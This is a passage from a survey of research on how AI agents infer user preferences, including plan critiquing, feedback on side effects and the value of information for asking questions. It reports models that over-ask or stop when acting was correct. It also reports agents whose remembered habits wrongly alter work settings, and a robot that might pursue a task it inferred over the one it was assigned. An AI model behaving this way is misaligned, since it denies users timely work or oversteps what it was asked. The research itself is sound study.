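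Even a well-written question is little help to a user who hasn't formed a preference yet. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) describes a user who asks for an essay with a "unique tone". The assistant asks what kind of tone, and the user doesn't know. After reading one draft that is too emotional and another that is too distant, the user realises that the essay should be personal but restrained.

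Researchers built a simulated user whose wishes form a tree from general to specific, such as an animal, then a pet, then a cat. The user can state only the wishes it has discovered, and it can't discover a specific wish before the more general one above it. If it hasn't yet discovered that it wants a cat, the question "What kind of pet?" gets a vague reply, but a question about cats or a draft with a cat in it reveals the wish. Options that are close but don't match also help by gradually narrowing down what the user wants. The researchers used this simulated user to train two small language models, rewarding them with one point for each wish discovered and deducting up to one point for long replies.

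The trained models learned to offer several options when the user was vague and to refine a single draft once the user was clear. On average, they uncovered roughly 10% more of the hidden preferences than the best alternative. Telling a model to help users discover what they wanted was less reliable. One of the two models responded by asking clarifying questions that the simulated user couldn't answer, and it did worse than with no instruction. A model trained only on creative writing also did better on other tasks, including travel plans, although the test included only ten travel plans.

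The results with people were much less clear. In a study of 75 participants in three groups, 84% of those who wrote with a trained model rated the interaction at 8 or more out of 10, compared with 80% for the ordinary model. If the groups were the same size, that is a difference of one person. Some participants said the trained model had anticipated their thoughts, while others found its options overwhelming.

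Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user only discovers wishes it was already disposed to have. It never forms new ones under the assistant's influence, and it never changes its mind. When they checked the 75 conversations, only 4 contained a genuine reversal of preference. That suggests it is reasonable to assume that users don't change their minds during short writing tasks. But a person who never reverses a preference may still have formed it in response to what the assistant offered.

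Writing also differs from planning in that a bad draft does no damage. To find out how Carla feels about a plan that deletes her files, an agent has to describe the plan to her before carrying it out.

### Testing a request against the plans it excludes

A request can contain preferences that the user would trade away. Someone may ask for restaurants rated at least 3.8 but be glad to eat at a lower-rated one that costs half as much. A planner that treats the rating as a requirement will never consider that restaurant. *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* tests whether agents can correct such requests before planning. The agent talks to a simulated user and revises the specification. A separate planner then searches only the plans that the revised specification allows.

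The agent can tighten or loosen conditions, or write a trade-off in this form:

original condition, or (relaxed condition and compensating condition)

For example, restaurants must be rated at least 3.8, or at least 3.3 if meals average under $30.

The simulated user has a hidden utility, a score for every possible plan:

utility = weighted average of how far the plan exceeds or falls short of expectations − penalty for overspending

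The average covers six preferences, such as cheap meals or well-rated lodging, and high-importance preferences count three times as much as low-importance ones. Going 10% over budget barely lowers a plan's utility, while spending twice the budget lowers it by a full point, as much as the difference between an average plan and a perfect one. The user accepts a plan if its utility is no more than 0.05 below that of the best plan the original request allows. The user also has one deal-breaker, which nothing can offset.

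Because the utility covers every plan, the researchers can calculate exactly how well a specification matches the acceptable plans. Recall is the share of the acceptable plans that the specification admits, and precision is the share of the admitted plans that are acceptable. Each plan counts in proportion to the distance between its utility and the acceptance threshold, so plans the user is nearly indifferent about hardly matter. Suppose the acceptable plans have weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and a specification admits the first of these and an unacceptable plan with a weight of 0.1. Recall is 0.3/0.6, or 50%, and precision is 0.3/0.4, or 75%. The overall score combines them:

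score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In this example it is 60 out of 100.

The agent has ten units of feedback. It uses one unit each time the user answers a question or judges a plan, and none when it looks up options.

#### A trip from Newark to Savannah

In one of the tasks, two people want a three-day trip for at most $1,400. The original specification also requires lodging rated at least 3.0 and restaurants that list no more than two cuisines on average. Only 20 of about 7.4 million itineraries meet these conditions. The simulated user cares a lot about cheap meals and very little about the number of cuisines, but the request mentions only the cuisines. A specification with the right trade-off allows up to six cuisines if meals average no more than $56. It admits 2,680 itineraries, 81% of which are acceptable.

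An agent that could only ask questions used all ten units and changed nothing. It correctly learned that the user preferred fewer cuisines, but not how readily the user would accept more cuisines in exchange for cheaper meals. The user rejected the resulting plan.

An agent that showed plans outside the request did better. The user accepted its second plan, in which the restaurants listed three cuisines on average, so the agent relaxed its limit on cuisines. After showing more plans, it raised the budget to $1,538 and allowed four cuisines. Its final specification allowed 47,420 itineraries, 41% of them acceptable, and the user accepted the $1,514 plan that the planner found. The agent only loosened these two limits and never discovered the trade-off between cuisines and meal costs.

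#### What the agents achieved

The researchers built 88 travel tasks and 87 shopping tasks. In travel, the first planner found an acceptable plan in 12% of tasks with the original request and in 55% when the one correct trade-off was added. A second planner went from 14% to 47%. Plans that ignored the user's stated preferences were acceptable in only 8% of travel tasks. In shopping, adding the trade-off raised the first planner's rate from 26% to 38% and the second's from 22% to 57%.

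The researchers put an unstated trade-off in every task and kept only tasks where it led to a clearly better plan. The results therefore show how much a planner can lose when a request omits a valuable trade-off, but not how often ordinary requests do.

None of the 14 agent systems tested on travel admitted more than 32% of the acceptable plans by weight, while the correct trade-off admitted 54%. Three quarters of the agents' actions were asking questions or checking plans without consulting the user, and only a tenth were showing the user a plan. Systems that showed more plans outside what the user had requested tended to admit more of the acceptable ones, but that could be because better models do both.

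To separate these explanations, the researchers gave a single model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, four different sets of instructions.

| Method | Score | Precision | Recall | Plans accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show one excluded plan at a time | 15.0 | 14.2 | 43.6 | 35% |
| Show pairs of plans to test a trade-off | 12.3 | 14.6 | 28.6 | 26% |
| Ask questions first | 5.3 | 14.7 | 9.6 | 22% |
| Revise without consulting the user | 3.5 | 6.9 | 22.9 | 19% |
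| *Original request* | 0.7 | 12.5 | 0.8 | 12% |
| *Correct trade-off added* | 21.5 | 26.5 | 53.8 | 55% |

The scores are averages over all 88 tasks, so they differ from the result of applying the formula to the average precision and recall. The scores are low partly because acceptable plans are rare, typically about 0.06% of possible itineraries. Showing plans also worked better than asking when the researchers repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

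However, the agents could ask only which direction the user preferred on one attribute, or how important that attribute was. The instructions for the ask-first method explicitly ruled out questions about trade-offs. An agent that asked, "Would you accept more cuisines if the meals were cheaper?" might have done much better. The experiment shows that reactions to complete plans are more useful than answers about single attributes. Decision analysts ask people to compare alternatives for the same reason.

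Showing plans didn't clearly improve the final result. When the same model could choose how to use its feedback, it produced acceptable plans in 31% to 36% of tasks, compared with 35% when it showed one plan at a time. Showing plans brought in many more acceptable plans, but also many that the user would reject. Most of the benefit came from the first few judgements, and the first one doubled the acceptance rate. The researchers suggest using early feedback to find acceptable plans that the request excludes, and later feedback to rule out bad ones.

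The hardest part was recognising which trade-off the user would accept. Agents that tested pairs of plans ended with a meaningful trade-off in only 28 of the 88 tasks. In those tasks they scored 20.1, close to the 23.7 for the correct trade-off.

#### The check with people, and its limits

The researchers compared the simulated user's judgements with those of 20 students. Each student read about six travellers and predicted whether each would choose a plan that met the original request or one that broke it. When the second plan offered the trade-off the researchers had planted, most students predicted in all six scenarios that the traveller would choose it. When it offered something the traveller didn't care about, most predicted in five scenarios that the traveller would keep to the request, and the students split evenly in the sixth. The simulated user agreed with 76% of the individual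 predictions, the highest rate any fixed set of answers could have reached, because the students disagreed with each other.

This is good evidence that the trade-offs are plausible. But the students were judging for a traveller with a written profile, so they didn't have to discover their own preferences. None of them talked to an agent, so we don't know whether showing plans would work as well with people as it did with the simulated user.

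The main limitation, which the researchers acknowledge, is that the simulated user's judgement of every itinerary is fixed before the conversation starts. The experiments therefore cover users like Carla, who recognise what they want, but not users like Dan, who are still working it out. If Dan's preferences changed as he looked at plans, there would be no fixed set of acceptable plans to measure against.

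Each task also has only one hidden trade-off, between two attributes of the same kind of option. A real traveller might accept a worse hotel to get a better flight, and cheaper restaurants to get a longer stay, on the same trip. The researchers scored each specification only on the options in a single task, so an agent could score well with a condition that happened to pick the right restaurants in Savannah but would fail in another city.

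### Bringing out objections to side effects

None of these studies tested whether showing users plans also brings out objections to side effects, but it seems likely to. Carla may never think to say, "Keep my travel documents on the laptop", but she can easily object to a plan that would remove them.

A user can react only to the effects that a plan's description mentions. An agent could describe deletion as "remove old items: 6 minutes, free" or as "permanently delete 200 files that have no other copy". She might accept the first description and reject the second, though both are accurate. Almost any description of a plan includes time and money, but someone has to decide which side effects to include.

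The experiments in *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* couldn't have revealed this problem. When showing one plan at a time, the agent was instructed to mention important drawbacks. But the simulated user judged each plan by its hidden utility, regardless of what the agent wrote, whereas a real person would be judging the agent's description.

A reasonable precaution would be for the agent to use its model of the laptop to work out what each plan changes, and to list those changes separately from the benefits. If there were hundreds of changes, it would have to group them and start with any that are irreversible or affect other people. It could also borrow suggestions from example critiquing, showing compression next to deletion and listing the lost files only under deletion. Carla would then see that she could keep her files by waiting six hours.

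A user's reaction to a whole plan doesn't tell the agent what the user thinks of each effect. If Ben rejects cloud storage, he could be objecting to the $30 fee or to the outside company. If he accepts it, he may have missed the line about the company or decided that the time saved was worth it. The agent could ask which part he objects to, or show him two plans with the same time and cost that differ only in who holds the files.

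The way an option is described may also help to create the user's objection. "Staff at another company could read your files" and "your files will be stored in encrypted form" might both be true of the same service, and a user with no settled view could object to the first description but accept the second.

Showing the user a plan can't reveal effects that are missing from the agent's model, such as the broken links in Carla's spreadsheet, or objections from people who never see the plan, such as her husband.

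## Learning from corrections, past choices and surroundings

Answering questions and reviewing plans take a user's time. People also reveal preferences when nobody asks, by stopping an agent halfway through a job, doing the job themselves or leaving things as they are. This evidence often takes no extra effort from the user, but it is harder to interpret than an answer because the same behavior may have several explanations.

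### Feedback on side effects

Saisubramanian and colleagues start with an agent that doesn't know which of its actions have unwelcome side effects. It collects feedback, trains a model to predict the penalty for each action, and then plans again within its slack. They compare five sources of feedback.

| Source | What happens | What the agent records | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty signals | a person states the exact penalty for actions picked at random | that penalty | people rarely know an exact figure |
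| Approval | a person accepts or rejects actions picked at random | zero, or a fixed penalty for a rejection | mild and severe harms look the same |
| Corrections | a person watches, stops the agent and names a better action | a fixed penalty for every other action in that situation | other acceptable actions look harmful |
| Demonstrations | a person does the whole task a few times | a fixed penalty wherever the agent would have acted differently | harmless differences look harmful, and situations not shown stay unknown |
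| Exploration | the agent tries actions at random, usually in a simulator | the penalty the simulator returns | most of the data comes from near the agent's usual route |

These biases could easily change the agent's plan on a laptop. If Carla stopped the agent as it was about to delete her files and told it to compress them, it would record cloud storage as unacceptable too. It would then compress her files every time, which costs her $20 more than cloud storage. The agent also counts any action that nobody interrupts as acceptable, so if a user looked away for a minute, it would treat everything it did in that time as approved.

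Approval has a different weakness in that it doesn't show how strongly a user objects. Suppose Ben's laptop can't compress files or take a new drive, which leaves deletion and cloud storage, and he rejects both. The agent gives them the same fixed penalty, so it chooses the cheaper plan and deletes files worth $500 to him, although avoiding the cloud is worth only $50 to him. If Ben rejected only severe harms, the agent would avoid this mistake but learn nothing about mild harms.

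*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) suggests a more careful reading of rejections by treating a punishment as a choice of what the person had expected over what the agent did. If a user expected compression and rejects the cloud, the agent learns that they prefer compression to the cloud, but not whether they would also prefer deletion to the cloud.

Saisubramanian and colleagues apply feedback to new situations using a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees. In their box-pushing task, the model's inputs include whether the robot is pushing the box and what surface it is on, so feedback about one patch of rug applies to every rug. When they removed the surface from the robot's model, the feedback seemed contradictory because pushing the box was only sometimes harmful, and the robot learned poorly. A laptop agent that tracked the age of files but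 not whether copies existed would have the same trouble learning from Carla.

The experiments used five box-pushing layouts and five driving layouts, each on a 15 × 15 grid. The robot could dirty a surface, and the car could splash water by driving fast through puddles. Mild harms had a penalty of 5, and severe ones, such as splashing a pedestrian, had 10. The agent needed few samples to learn from corrections, because each one also gives it an acceptable action. Penalty signals and strict approval greatly reduced the harm after 500 queries. Demonstrations were better than no feedback, but more of them didn't always remove the harm.

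Exploration worked about equally well whether the agent tried a random action 10%, 50% or 90% of the time. At every rate, the agent learned mostly about situations near its usual route, which were often the ones that mattered. When the robot couldn't avoid dirtying something, strict approval did worse than before, because the robot couldn't tell which surface would be less harmful to dirty. Saisubramanian and colleagues simulated the person in these experiments and left human mistakes to future work.

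### Rearranging the surroundings

A person who sees a robot heading for a rug can also move the rug. In the method that Saisubramanian and colleagues propose, the agent shows a few examples of the route it plans to take. The person estimates the harm and picks the change to the room with the greatest benefit:

benefit = penalty before the change − penalty after it − cost of the change

The agent then plans again. If the agent can no longer complete its task within its slack, or the harm doesn't decrease, the person undoes the change and tries another.

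A simulated room with a rug and a vase could be changed in 24 ways, such as by covering the rug, moving the vase to a corner or blocking off the area. It took at most five example routes to find a change that removed the harm without altering the robot's route. Considering only three dissimilar changes worked about as well and halved the number of changes the person had to try. On a simulated road with potholes, trying every useful change removed the harm after ten example routes, but considering only four changes reduced the harm without eliminating it. Learning from approvals failed in both settings, partly because the agents' models didn't include the features that caused the harm.

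Rearranging the robot's surroundings can solve problems that feedback can't. If a rug covers the whole floor, the robot can't avoid it, but the user can put a protective sheet over it. To do this, the user must be able to predict what the robot will do and have the time and skill to make the change.

The agent also learns nothing about why the change was needed. Carla could protect her 200 files by moving them to a folder the agent can't open, but then the agent couldn't search that folder if she later asked it to find an old tax return. Saisubramanian and colleagues warn that such changes can interfere with future tasks and with other agents.

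### What an intact vase suggests

People also arrange their surroundings for their own reasons before an agent arrives, and *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) uses the result as evidence of what they want. In its main example, Alice tells a robot to go to a door but forgets to mention a vase in the way. The vase is intact even though she has been walking around the room, which suggests that she has been avoiding it.

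This is a Bayesian update. Suppose the robot gives even odds that Alice minds if the vase breaks. Someone who minds knocks it over on 1% of walks past it, and someone who doesn't mind knocks it over on 20%. After ten walks, the vase would still be intact with a probability of 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90 if she minds and 0.80¹⁰ ≈ 0.11 if she doesn't. The new probability that she minds is:

(0.5 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.11) ≈ 0.89

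After a single walk, the probability would be only 0.55. If the vase were on a high shelf, it would survive whether she minded or not, and the probability would stay at 0.5. The same reasoning applies to Carla's old files. If she has cleared space several times and always left those 200 files alone, she probably wants them. If she has never cleared any space, the fact that they are still there is almost no evidence that she wants them.

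Shah and colleagues' algorithm goes through every sequence of user actions that could have led to the present situation, and looks for the user preferences that make this situation most likely. Like the logistic formula for comparing plans, it allows for the user's mistakes. It then adds the inferred preferences to the goal the user gave the robot.

Unlike a penalty on all change, this method can recognise welcome side effects. In one test, a toy train runs on batteries. Alice started with two, and now one is gone and the train is still running. The algorithm infers that she wants the train to run and doesn't mind using up batteries, so the robot replaces the battery without being told to. Relative reachability, the measure of lost options described earlier, counts using the battery as harm, so a robot using that measure lets the train stop unless its instructions mention the train.

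The inference can mislead the robot in several ways:

- Alice may never have had a chance to cause the harm. In one test, the robot knew where she had started, and no sensible route from there passed the vase. It therefore learned nothing from the intact vase and broke it. When it didn't know where she had started, it considered routes that did pass the vase, and avoided it.
- The robot may be wrong about how long she has been there. If it assumes too short a time, it learns little. If it assumes too long a time, it still learns what to avoid but can miss what she wants done. Two apples in a basket suggest an interest in apples after a few minutes, but indifference after a whole day.
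- People may value something they did nothing to bring about. Everyone wants oxygen in the air, but human behaviour doesn't explain why it is there.

The algorithm can also infer tasks nobody assigned. In a test with no instructions, it inferred from the apples in a basket that Alice wanted more, so the robot picked more. Shah and colleagues aren't sure this is desirable, because a robot might do the task it inferred instead of the one it was given.

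Their tests used small grids, a complete model of how the world works and a handwritten list of features. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to simulated robots with continuous movement. The new program learns the features itself and trains neural networks to simulate backwards from the present. From a single snapshot of a robot "cheetah" balancing on its front leg, the program learned to make the robot balance in much the same way, though the robot sometimes fell over.

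Reconstructing the past didn't always work better than a simpler method. Given one snapshot of the cheetah running backwards, reconstruction scored about 5,700 points, while a much simpler rule, staying similar to the snapshot, scored 12,400. A program trained on the true reward scored 13,400. On balancing a pole, however, the simple rule scored 6 out of 1,000 and reconstruction scored 303.

Lindner and colleagues describe two further problems. A messy room doesn't show how clean its owner would like it to be if he is too busy to tidy it. The method also assumes that one person shaped the surroundings, when usually several people did. Carla's old files, for example, may have survived because her husband wanted the photographs.

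### Remembering a user across tasks

An agent that works for the same person for months can also learn from earlier tasks. But it can remember only the preferences the user has revealed, and some don't come up until it is too late to ask about them.

In *Ask Now, Use Later*, Wu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents ask about preferences they will need only later. They gave 20 simulated users a total of 284 hidden rules, such as avoiding crowded or loud events. An agent first handled 22 to 38 everyday sessions for each user and could ask anything. The users answered questions but never volunteered a rule. Then they went offline, and the agent faced tasks where the right action depended on a rule, such as deciding whether to accept an invitation to a crowded event.

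Eight language models got between 15.0% and 23.7% of these tasks right. When the researchers told them the relevant rule, they got between 82.5% and 96.7% right, so the models could usually apply the rules but hadn't discovered them. Encouraging the models to ask about lasting preferences raised their scores by at most 11.9 points. Requiring one such question per session led seven of the eight to ask regularly, but only 6% to 10% of their questions matched a hidden rule.

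The researchers designed the tasks so that an agent that didn't know the rule would tend to choose wrongly, which means the low scores don't represent ordinary performance. Newer models have also replaced those tested, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. But the result for required questions suggests that asking more questions doesn't help much unless the agent has some idea what to ask about.

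Asking about a preference may not be worthwhile for any single task, even if the answer would help over many. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that doesn't know which airline seats a user prefers. The burden of asking the user counts as a loss of 0.15, on a scale where a perfect result is worth 1, and knowing the answer improves each booking by 0.05. An agent that considers only the current booking will never ask, but over four bookings the answer would add 0.20, more than the 0.15 lost by asking.

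In simulated travel, shopping and scheduling tasks, 34.4% of the missing preferences worth asking about over 20 tasks were of this kind. An agent that valued each question only by its benefit to the current task learned 5.1% of these preferences, while one that added up the expected gains over future tasks learned 80.3%. Asking about every unknown preference was worse than asking nothing, because the burden of the questions outweighed the value of the answers.

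#### How well preferences transfer

*Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) studies whether preferences learned on one kind of task help with another. The agent talks briefly with the user and writes down what it learns as plain-language rules, such as that drinks should be cold. If its accuracy later drops unexpectedly, it can ask again. It adopts revised rules only if they do at least as well as the old ones on the decisions it has already made.

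In a study with 30 people, the agent chose the preferred option in 84.0% of kitchen tasks like those it had learned from. On new tasks, some unrelated to kitchens, it scored 87.3%. An agent that kept the whole conversation instead of writing rules scored 69.5% and 85.3%, so the rules made a clear difference only on the familiar tasks. Rules written by one language model also often worked for another.

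However, the new tasks all tested the same preferences as the old ones, so the rules always applied. The study therefore shows that an agent can carry a preference over to a new task, but not that it can tell when a preference doesn't apply.

#### When a remembered habit doesn't apply

Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, tested this second ability. They wrote 105 scenarios that combined memories of a user's personal life with an unrelated professional task. In one, the agent has to merge a large product catalogue and remembers that the user skims novels. It should choose a comprehensive check of the data, but the memory may lead it to choose a quick one.

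One study ran eight models with no memories, with neutral memories, and with memories of a trait such as impatience or thrift. Compared with having no memories, neutral memories changed between 5% and 12% of important settings for the worse, while memories of the trait changed between 38% and 83% for the worse.

The scenarios are a worst case, because a program rewrote each one up to four times to make the effect as strong as possible on one model, GPT-5.2. The program also often used similar words in the memories and the settings. When the researchers swapped memories between scenarios to remove the shared words, Gemini 3.1 Pro still showed 85% of the effect, but GPT-5.4 showed only 41%. The figures don't measure how often irrelevant memories distort real tasks.

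Neither of the two defences tested was reliable. Telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories reduced the rate from 50% to 33%, still far above the 7% for neutral memories. A separate filter removed every misleading memory from the original scenarios, but on 50 harder cases it kept only 61% of the relevant memories and let through about 10% of the irrelevant ones. It did poorly on indirect connections, such as the relevance of a user's ethical views to planning a vegetarian meal.

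If Carla always books the cheapest flight, an agent with this weakness might delete her files because deletion is free. The agent should at least record where a preference came from. "Carla chose the cheapest flight for a weekend trip" is a safer note than "Carla prefers the cheapest option". Dabas and colleagues found that memory software often removes this context. Keeping it isn't a complete solution, because the memories in their main test included their context and the weakness still appeared.

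### Preference, habit, constraint or ignorance

Even when a past choice is relevant, the agent may not know the reason for it. Suppose Eva has never paid for cloud storage. She may dislike the price or the privacy risk. Her employer may forbid it, she may be used to clearing her disk by hand, or she may never have heard of it. These reasons call for different plans, but she wouldn't have paid under any of them, so seeing her not pay for another year wouldn't help the agent tell which reason is right.

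Methods that learn from repeated choices often do not address this problem. *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences* (Gan, Tang and Liu, 2026) describes an agent that learns which tool a user prefers for a job, such as which app to order coffee from. A small program on the user's device records which tools the user accepts or rejects. The language model chooses the tool only when a request names one.

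They tested it with 50 simulated users, 60 tools and 500 requests per user. When each user always wanted the same tool for a given type of job, the agent picked correctly on 84.3% of new requests, compared with 53.4% for a language model with a full log of past successes and failures in its prompt. With more varied preferences, the figures were 46.2% and 32.9%. Keeping statistics predicted choices better here, but the simulation drew the right answer from the user's habits, so habit and preference were the same by definition. They can differ in real people, who may order from the same coffee app every day because they have never seen a better one.

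*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) looked at how people infer someone's preferences from their behaviour, and found little support for the simple rule that people value most what they choose most. The paper recommends that a program consider several models of how a person decides, and stay uncertain about both their preferences and their other traits when the behaviour is ambiguous. For Eva, that means keeping all five explanations open until an observation favours one.

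| Why Eva has never paid | What would point to this explanation |
|---|---|
| The price | she uses free storage but stops when she reaches the limit |
| The privacy risk | she turns down free storage too, or uploads music but not private papers |
| Her employer's ban | she pays for storage on her own laptop but not on her work laptop |
| Habit | she knows about cloud storage but tries it only when a new laptop disrupts her routine |
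| Ignorance | she signs up soon after a colleague tells her about it |

Suppose the agent gives each explanation a 20% chance, then sees Eva start using a free storage service on her work laptop. As a rough guess, the chance of this is 50% if she objects to the price, 5% each for the privacy risk and the ban, and 10% each for habit and ignorance. Bayes' rule raises the probability of the price explanation to 63% and lowers the privacy risk and the ban to 6% each. A plan with a small fee might still suit her if it saved enough time.

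An agent would infer different preferences from the same behaviour if it made different assumptions about how people act. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes learning the link between behaviour and preferences from examples in which the preferences are already known. This avoids assuming that people act rationally. But someone must first establish the true preferences in those examples, and the link may not hold for people who behave differently.

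An agent can't safely test Eva's preferences by moving her files to the cloud and waiting for a complaint. If she cares about privacy, the move would harm her, and if she didn't complain, she might not have noticed. The agent could instead mention the cloud option and its price the next time her disk is full, which would rule out ignorance as an explanation. If she still declined, the agent would need to ask her why or see whether she used a free service.

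## Deciding whether to ask, act or stop

An agent that doesn't know why Eva has never paid for cloud storage could ask her, but the answer may not be worth her time. The agent can estimate this before it interrupts her:

value of a question = expected loss without asking − expected loss with the answer

An agent should ask the user a question only if the value of the information it would gain outweighs the burden of the interruption. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces this idea, the value of information, to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966.

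### Two questions about the laptop

Suppose the agent has ruled out deletion and has to choose between compression (six hours, free) and cloud storage (one hour, $30).

Dan doesn't mind outside storage, and his value of time is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $20 an hour. At the average of $10, compression has an expected loss of $60 and the cloud $40, so without asking, the agent would choose the cloud. If it asks "Compression or cloud?", Dan picks compression 30% of the time, with an average loss of $18, and the cloud otherwise, with an average loss of $43. The expected loss falls to $35.50, as in the earlier example, so the question is worth $4.50.

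Now suppose a user values an hour at $10 and is equally likely to value keeping files off outside servers at $0 or $50. Compression costs this user $60. The cloud costs either $40 or $90, an average of $65, so without asking, the agent would compress the files. If it asks about outside storage, it can use the cloud when that costs $40 and compress the files otherwise. This lowers the expected cost from $60 to $50, so the question is worth $10.

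Answering might take a minute, which costs 17 cents at $10 an hour, so both questions look worth asking. But if the user is concentrating on something else and the interruption costs $7, only the second is worth asking.

A question is worth nothing if no answer would change the plan, for example if the agent were already certain that Dan values his time at more than $6 an hour. A question is also worth less if the answers are unreliable. If one in ten answers about outside storage were wrong, that question would be worth $7.50 instead of $10.

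In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had language models do this calculation. The model lists what the user might want, gives each possibility a probability and simulates the answers to several questions. It asks the best question if the expected gain exceeds a fixed penalty per question, and otherwise acts. In tests that included medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and shopping, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 settings. Unlike an agent that asks whenever its confidence is low, the method accounts for how bad a mistake would be.

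The method looks only one question ahead, which can make it stop too soon. Suppose the cloud is acceptable only if Carla and her husband both agree, each has a 50% chance of agreeing, and using it against either's wishes would cost $100. Even if Carla says yes, the cloud is still too risky, so asking her alone is worth nothing and the agent asks neither of them. Asking both would be worth $5, because there is a 25% chance that both would agree and save $20.

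### What an interruption costs

The disruption a question causes is harder to estimate than the time it takes to answer. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* cites studies showing that the timing of an interruption affects how well people work, and that they need time to recover from a badly timed one.

*Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) scores the burden of each question from 1 to 3. Every question gets one point, plus up to one more if it is hard to read and up to one more if it wasn't worth asking, for instance because the user had already answered it or the agent could have looked it up. Two annotators compared pairs of conversations with the same number of questions. In 75% of the judgements where they saw a difference, they found the higher-scoring conversation more tiring. Question length predicted their judgements little better than chance.

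Zhang and colleagues also tested a version of the value-of-information method on customer-service tasks. It burdened users slightly more than an agent that asked freely, and it earned less reward. Their version scored questions by how much they would reveal about the user's needs. This may explain the poor result, because a question can reveal a lot about Dan without changing which plan is best for him.

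### When the agent can't undo a mistake

If deletion is an option again, the calculation must include the loss from deleting files the user wanted, and that loss could be almost any size.

Suppose an hour is worth $10 and the user doesn't mind outside storage, so deletion costs $1 in time and the cloud costs $40. The agent thinks the user probably doesn't want the 200 files. Let p be the chance that the user does want them, and H the loss if the agent deletes them in that case. If the agent would otherwise delete the files, asking is worth p × (H − $39). If it would otherwise use the cloud, asking is worth (1 − p) × $39.

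| Chance the user wants the files | Loss if they do | Expected loss from deletion | Plan without asking | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $500 | $6 | delete | $4.61 |
| 2% | $500 | $11 | delete | $9.22 |
| 0.01% | $100,000 | $11 | delete | $10.00 |
| 0.1% | $100,000 | $101 | cloud | $38.96 |

If an interruption costs $7, an error of one percentage point in the agent's probability estimate can determine whether it asks about files worth $500 or deletes them. For files worth $100,000 to their owner, such as the only photographs of a parent, the important difference is between one chance in 10,000 and one in 1,000. An agent has no data to distinguish those two probabilities for one person's old files, and a figure that small from a language model is probably a guess.

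If the agent overestimates p, the worst result is a needless question or $39 wasted on the cloud, but the loss from underestimating p has no such limit. So when the agent can't put an upper limit on H, it should not delete anything without asking, however unlikely the harm seems.

The agent doesn't always need to ask. Because the cloud is available and using it is reversible, a question is never worth more than $39 here. If waking a sleeping user would cost more than that, the agent should use the cloud and ask about deletion later.

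If every available plan is irreversible and nobody can answer, the agent can stop. Leaving the disk full overnight might cost the user $5, and in the morning the files will still be there to ask about. Stopping is a poor default when delay is harmful. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to send firefighters to a burning building, where refusing could be one of the least safe responses.

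### A rule for acting, asking or changing the request

An agent can sometimes decide whether to ask without any probabilities. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, propose this rule:

- Act if some action is acceptable under every preference the user might have.
- Ask if each possible preference has an acceptable action but no single action suits them all.
- Propose a change to the request if no action meets its requirements, choosing the cheapest change that the user permits.

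If Dan wanted the space within two hours, for free and without losing any files, no plan would meet all three requirements. The agent should propose extending the deadline to six hours or spending $30, rather than ask how much he values his time, which wouldn't help.

When questions are free, the rule gives the same result as calculating the value of a question, because a question is worth nothing exactly when one plan is best whatever the answer. The two can differ when interruptions have a cost. In Dan's first case, neither plan is best for every value of time, so an agent following the rule would ask, even if Dan is in a meeting and the answer is worth only $4.50.

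Li and colleagues built a test from pairs of tasks that have the same kind of gap or requirement but call for different responses. In one set, four residents choose an apartment together.

| Apartment | Rent | Commute in minutes | Rank given by residents 1 to 4 | Worst rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,500 | 36 | 3, 3, 1, 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 39 | 4, 2, 3, 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 18 | 2, 4, 2, 4 | 4 |
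| 4 | 7,000 | 52 | 1, 1, 4, 2 | 4 |

In the first pair of cases, the model doesn't know one of resident 1's preferences. The group wants the apartment whose lowest ranking by any resident is the highest, which is apartment 1. If the model doesn't know whether resident 1 prefers apartment 1 or 3, it should act, because apartment 1 wins either way. If it doesn't know whether she prefers apartment 1 or 2, it should ask her, because her answer determines which one wins.

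In the second pair, the rankings are complete but the group hasn't settled how to combine them. Adding up the ranks and counting first places both favour apartment 4, so if the group is considering only those two methods, the model should act. If the group might also go by the worst rank, which favours apartment 1, the model should ask, because nobody has said that a majority of methods should decide.

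The third pair adds limits. With rent of at most 10,000 and a commute of at most 18 minutes, only apartment 3 qualifies. If the rent limit is 7,000, no apartment does, and the model should propose raising either the rent limit to 10,000 or the commute limit to 52 minutes.

The full test had 4,320 tasks about apartments, meetings, sharing out objects and matching two groups of people. Acting was the right response in half of them.

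| Model | Correct decisions | Pairs with both decisions correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.6% | 85.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.5% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.3% | 76.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 83.5% | 70.4% |

Most of the errors came from asking or stopping when the model should have acted. GPT-6 Astra made 303 of its 321 errors this way, and Claude Sonnet 5 made 468 of its 551. GPT-6 Astra recognised all 720 requests that no action could satisfy.

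The instructions made a large difference. On a subset of the tasks, GPT-6 Astra got 85.7% of pairs right with the original wording. Its score rose to 89.2% when the researchers spelled out what an answer had to contain, and to 95.2% when they also asked for evidence, such as the best action under each possible preference. Claude and Gemini improved too. A designer could therefore have an agent write down the best plan for each possible answer before it decides whether to ask, since it has no reason to ask if the plans are all the same.

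### Answering when the preferences don't settle the matter

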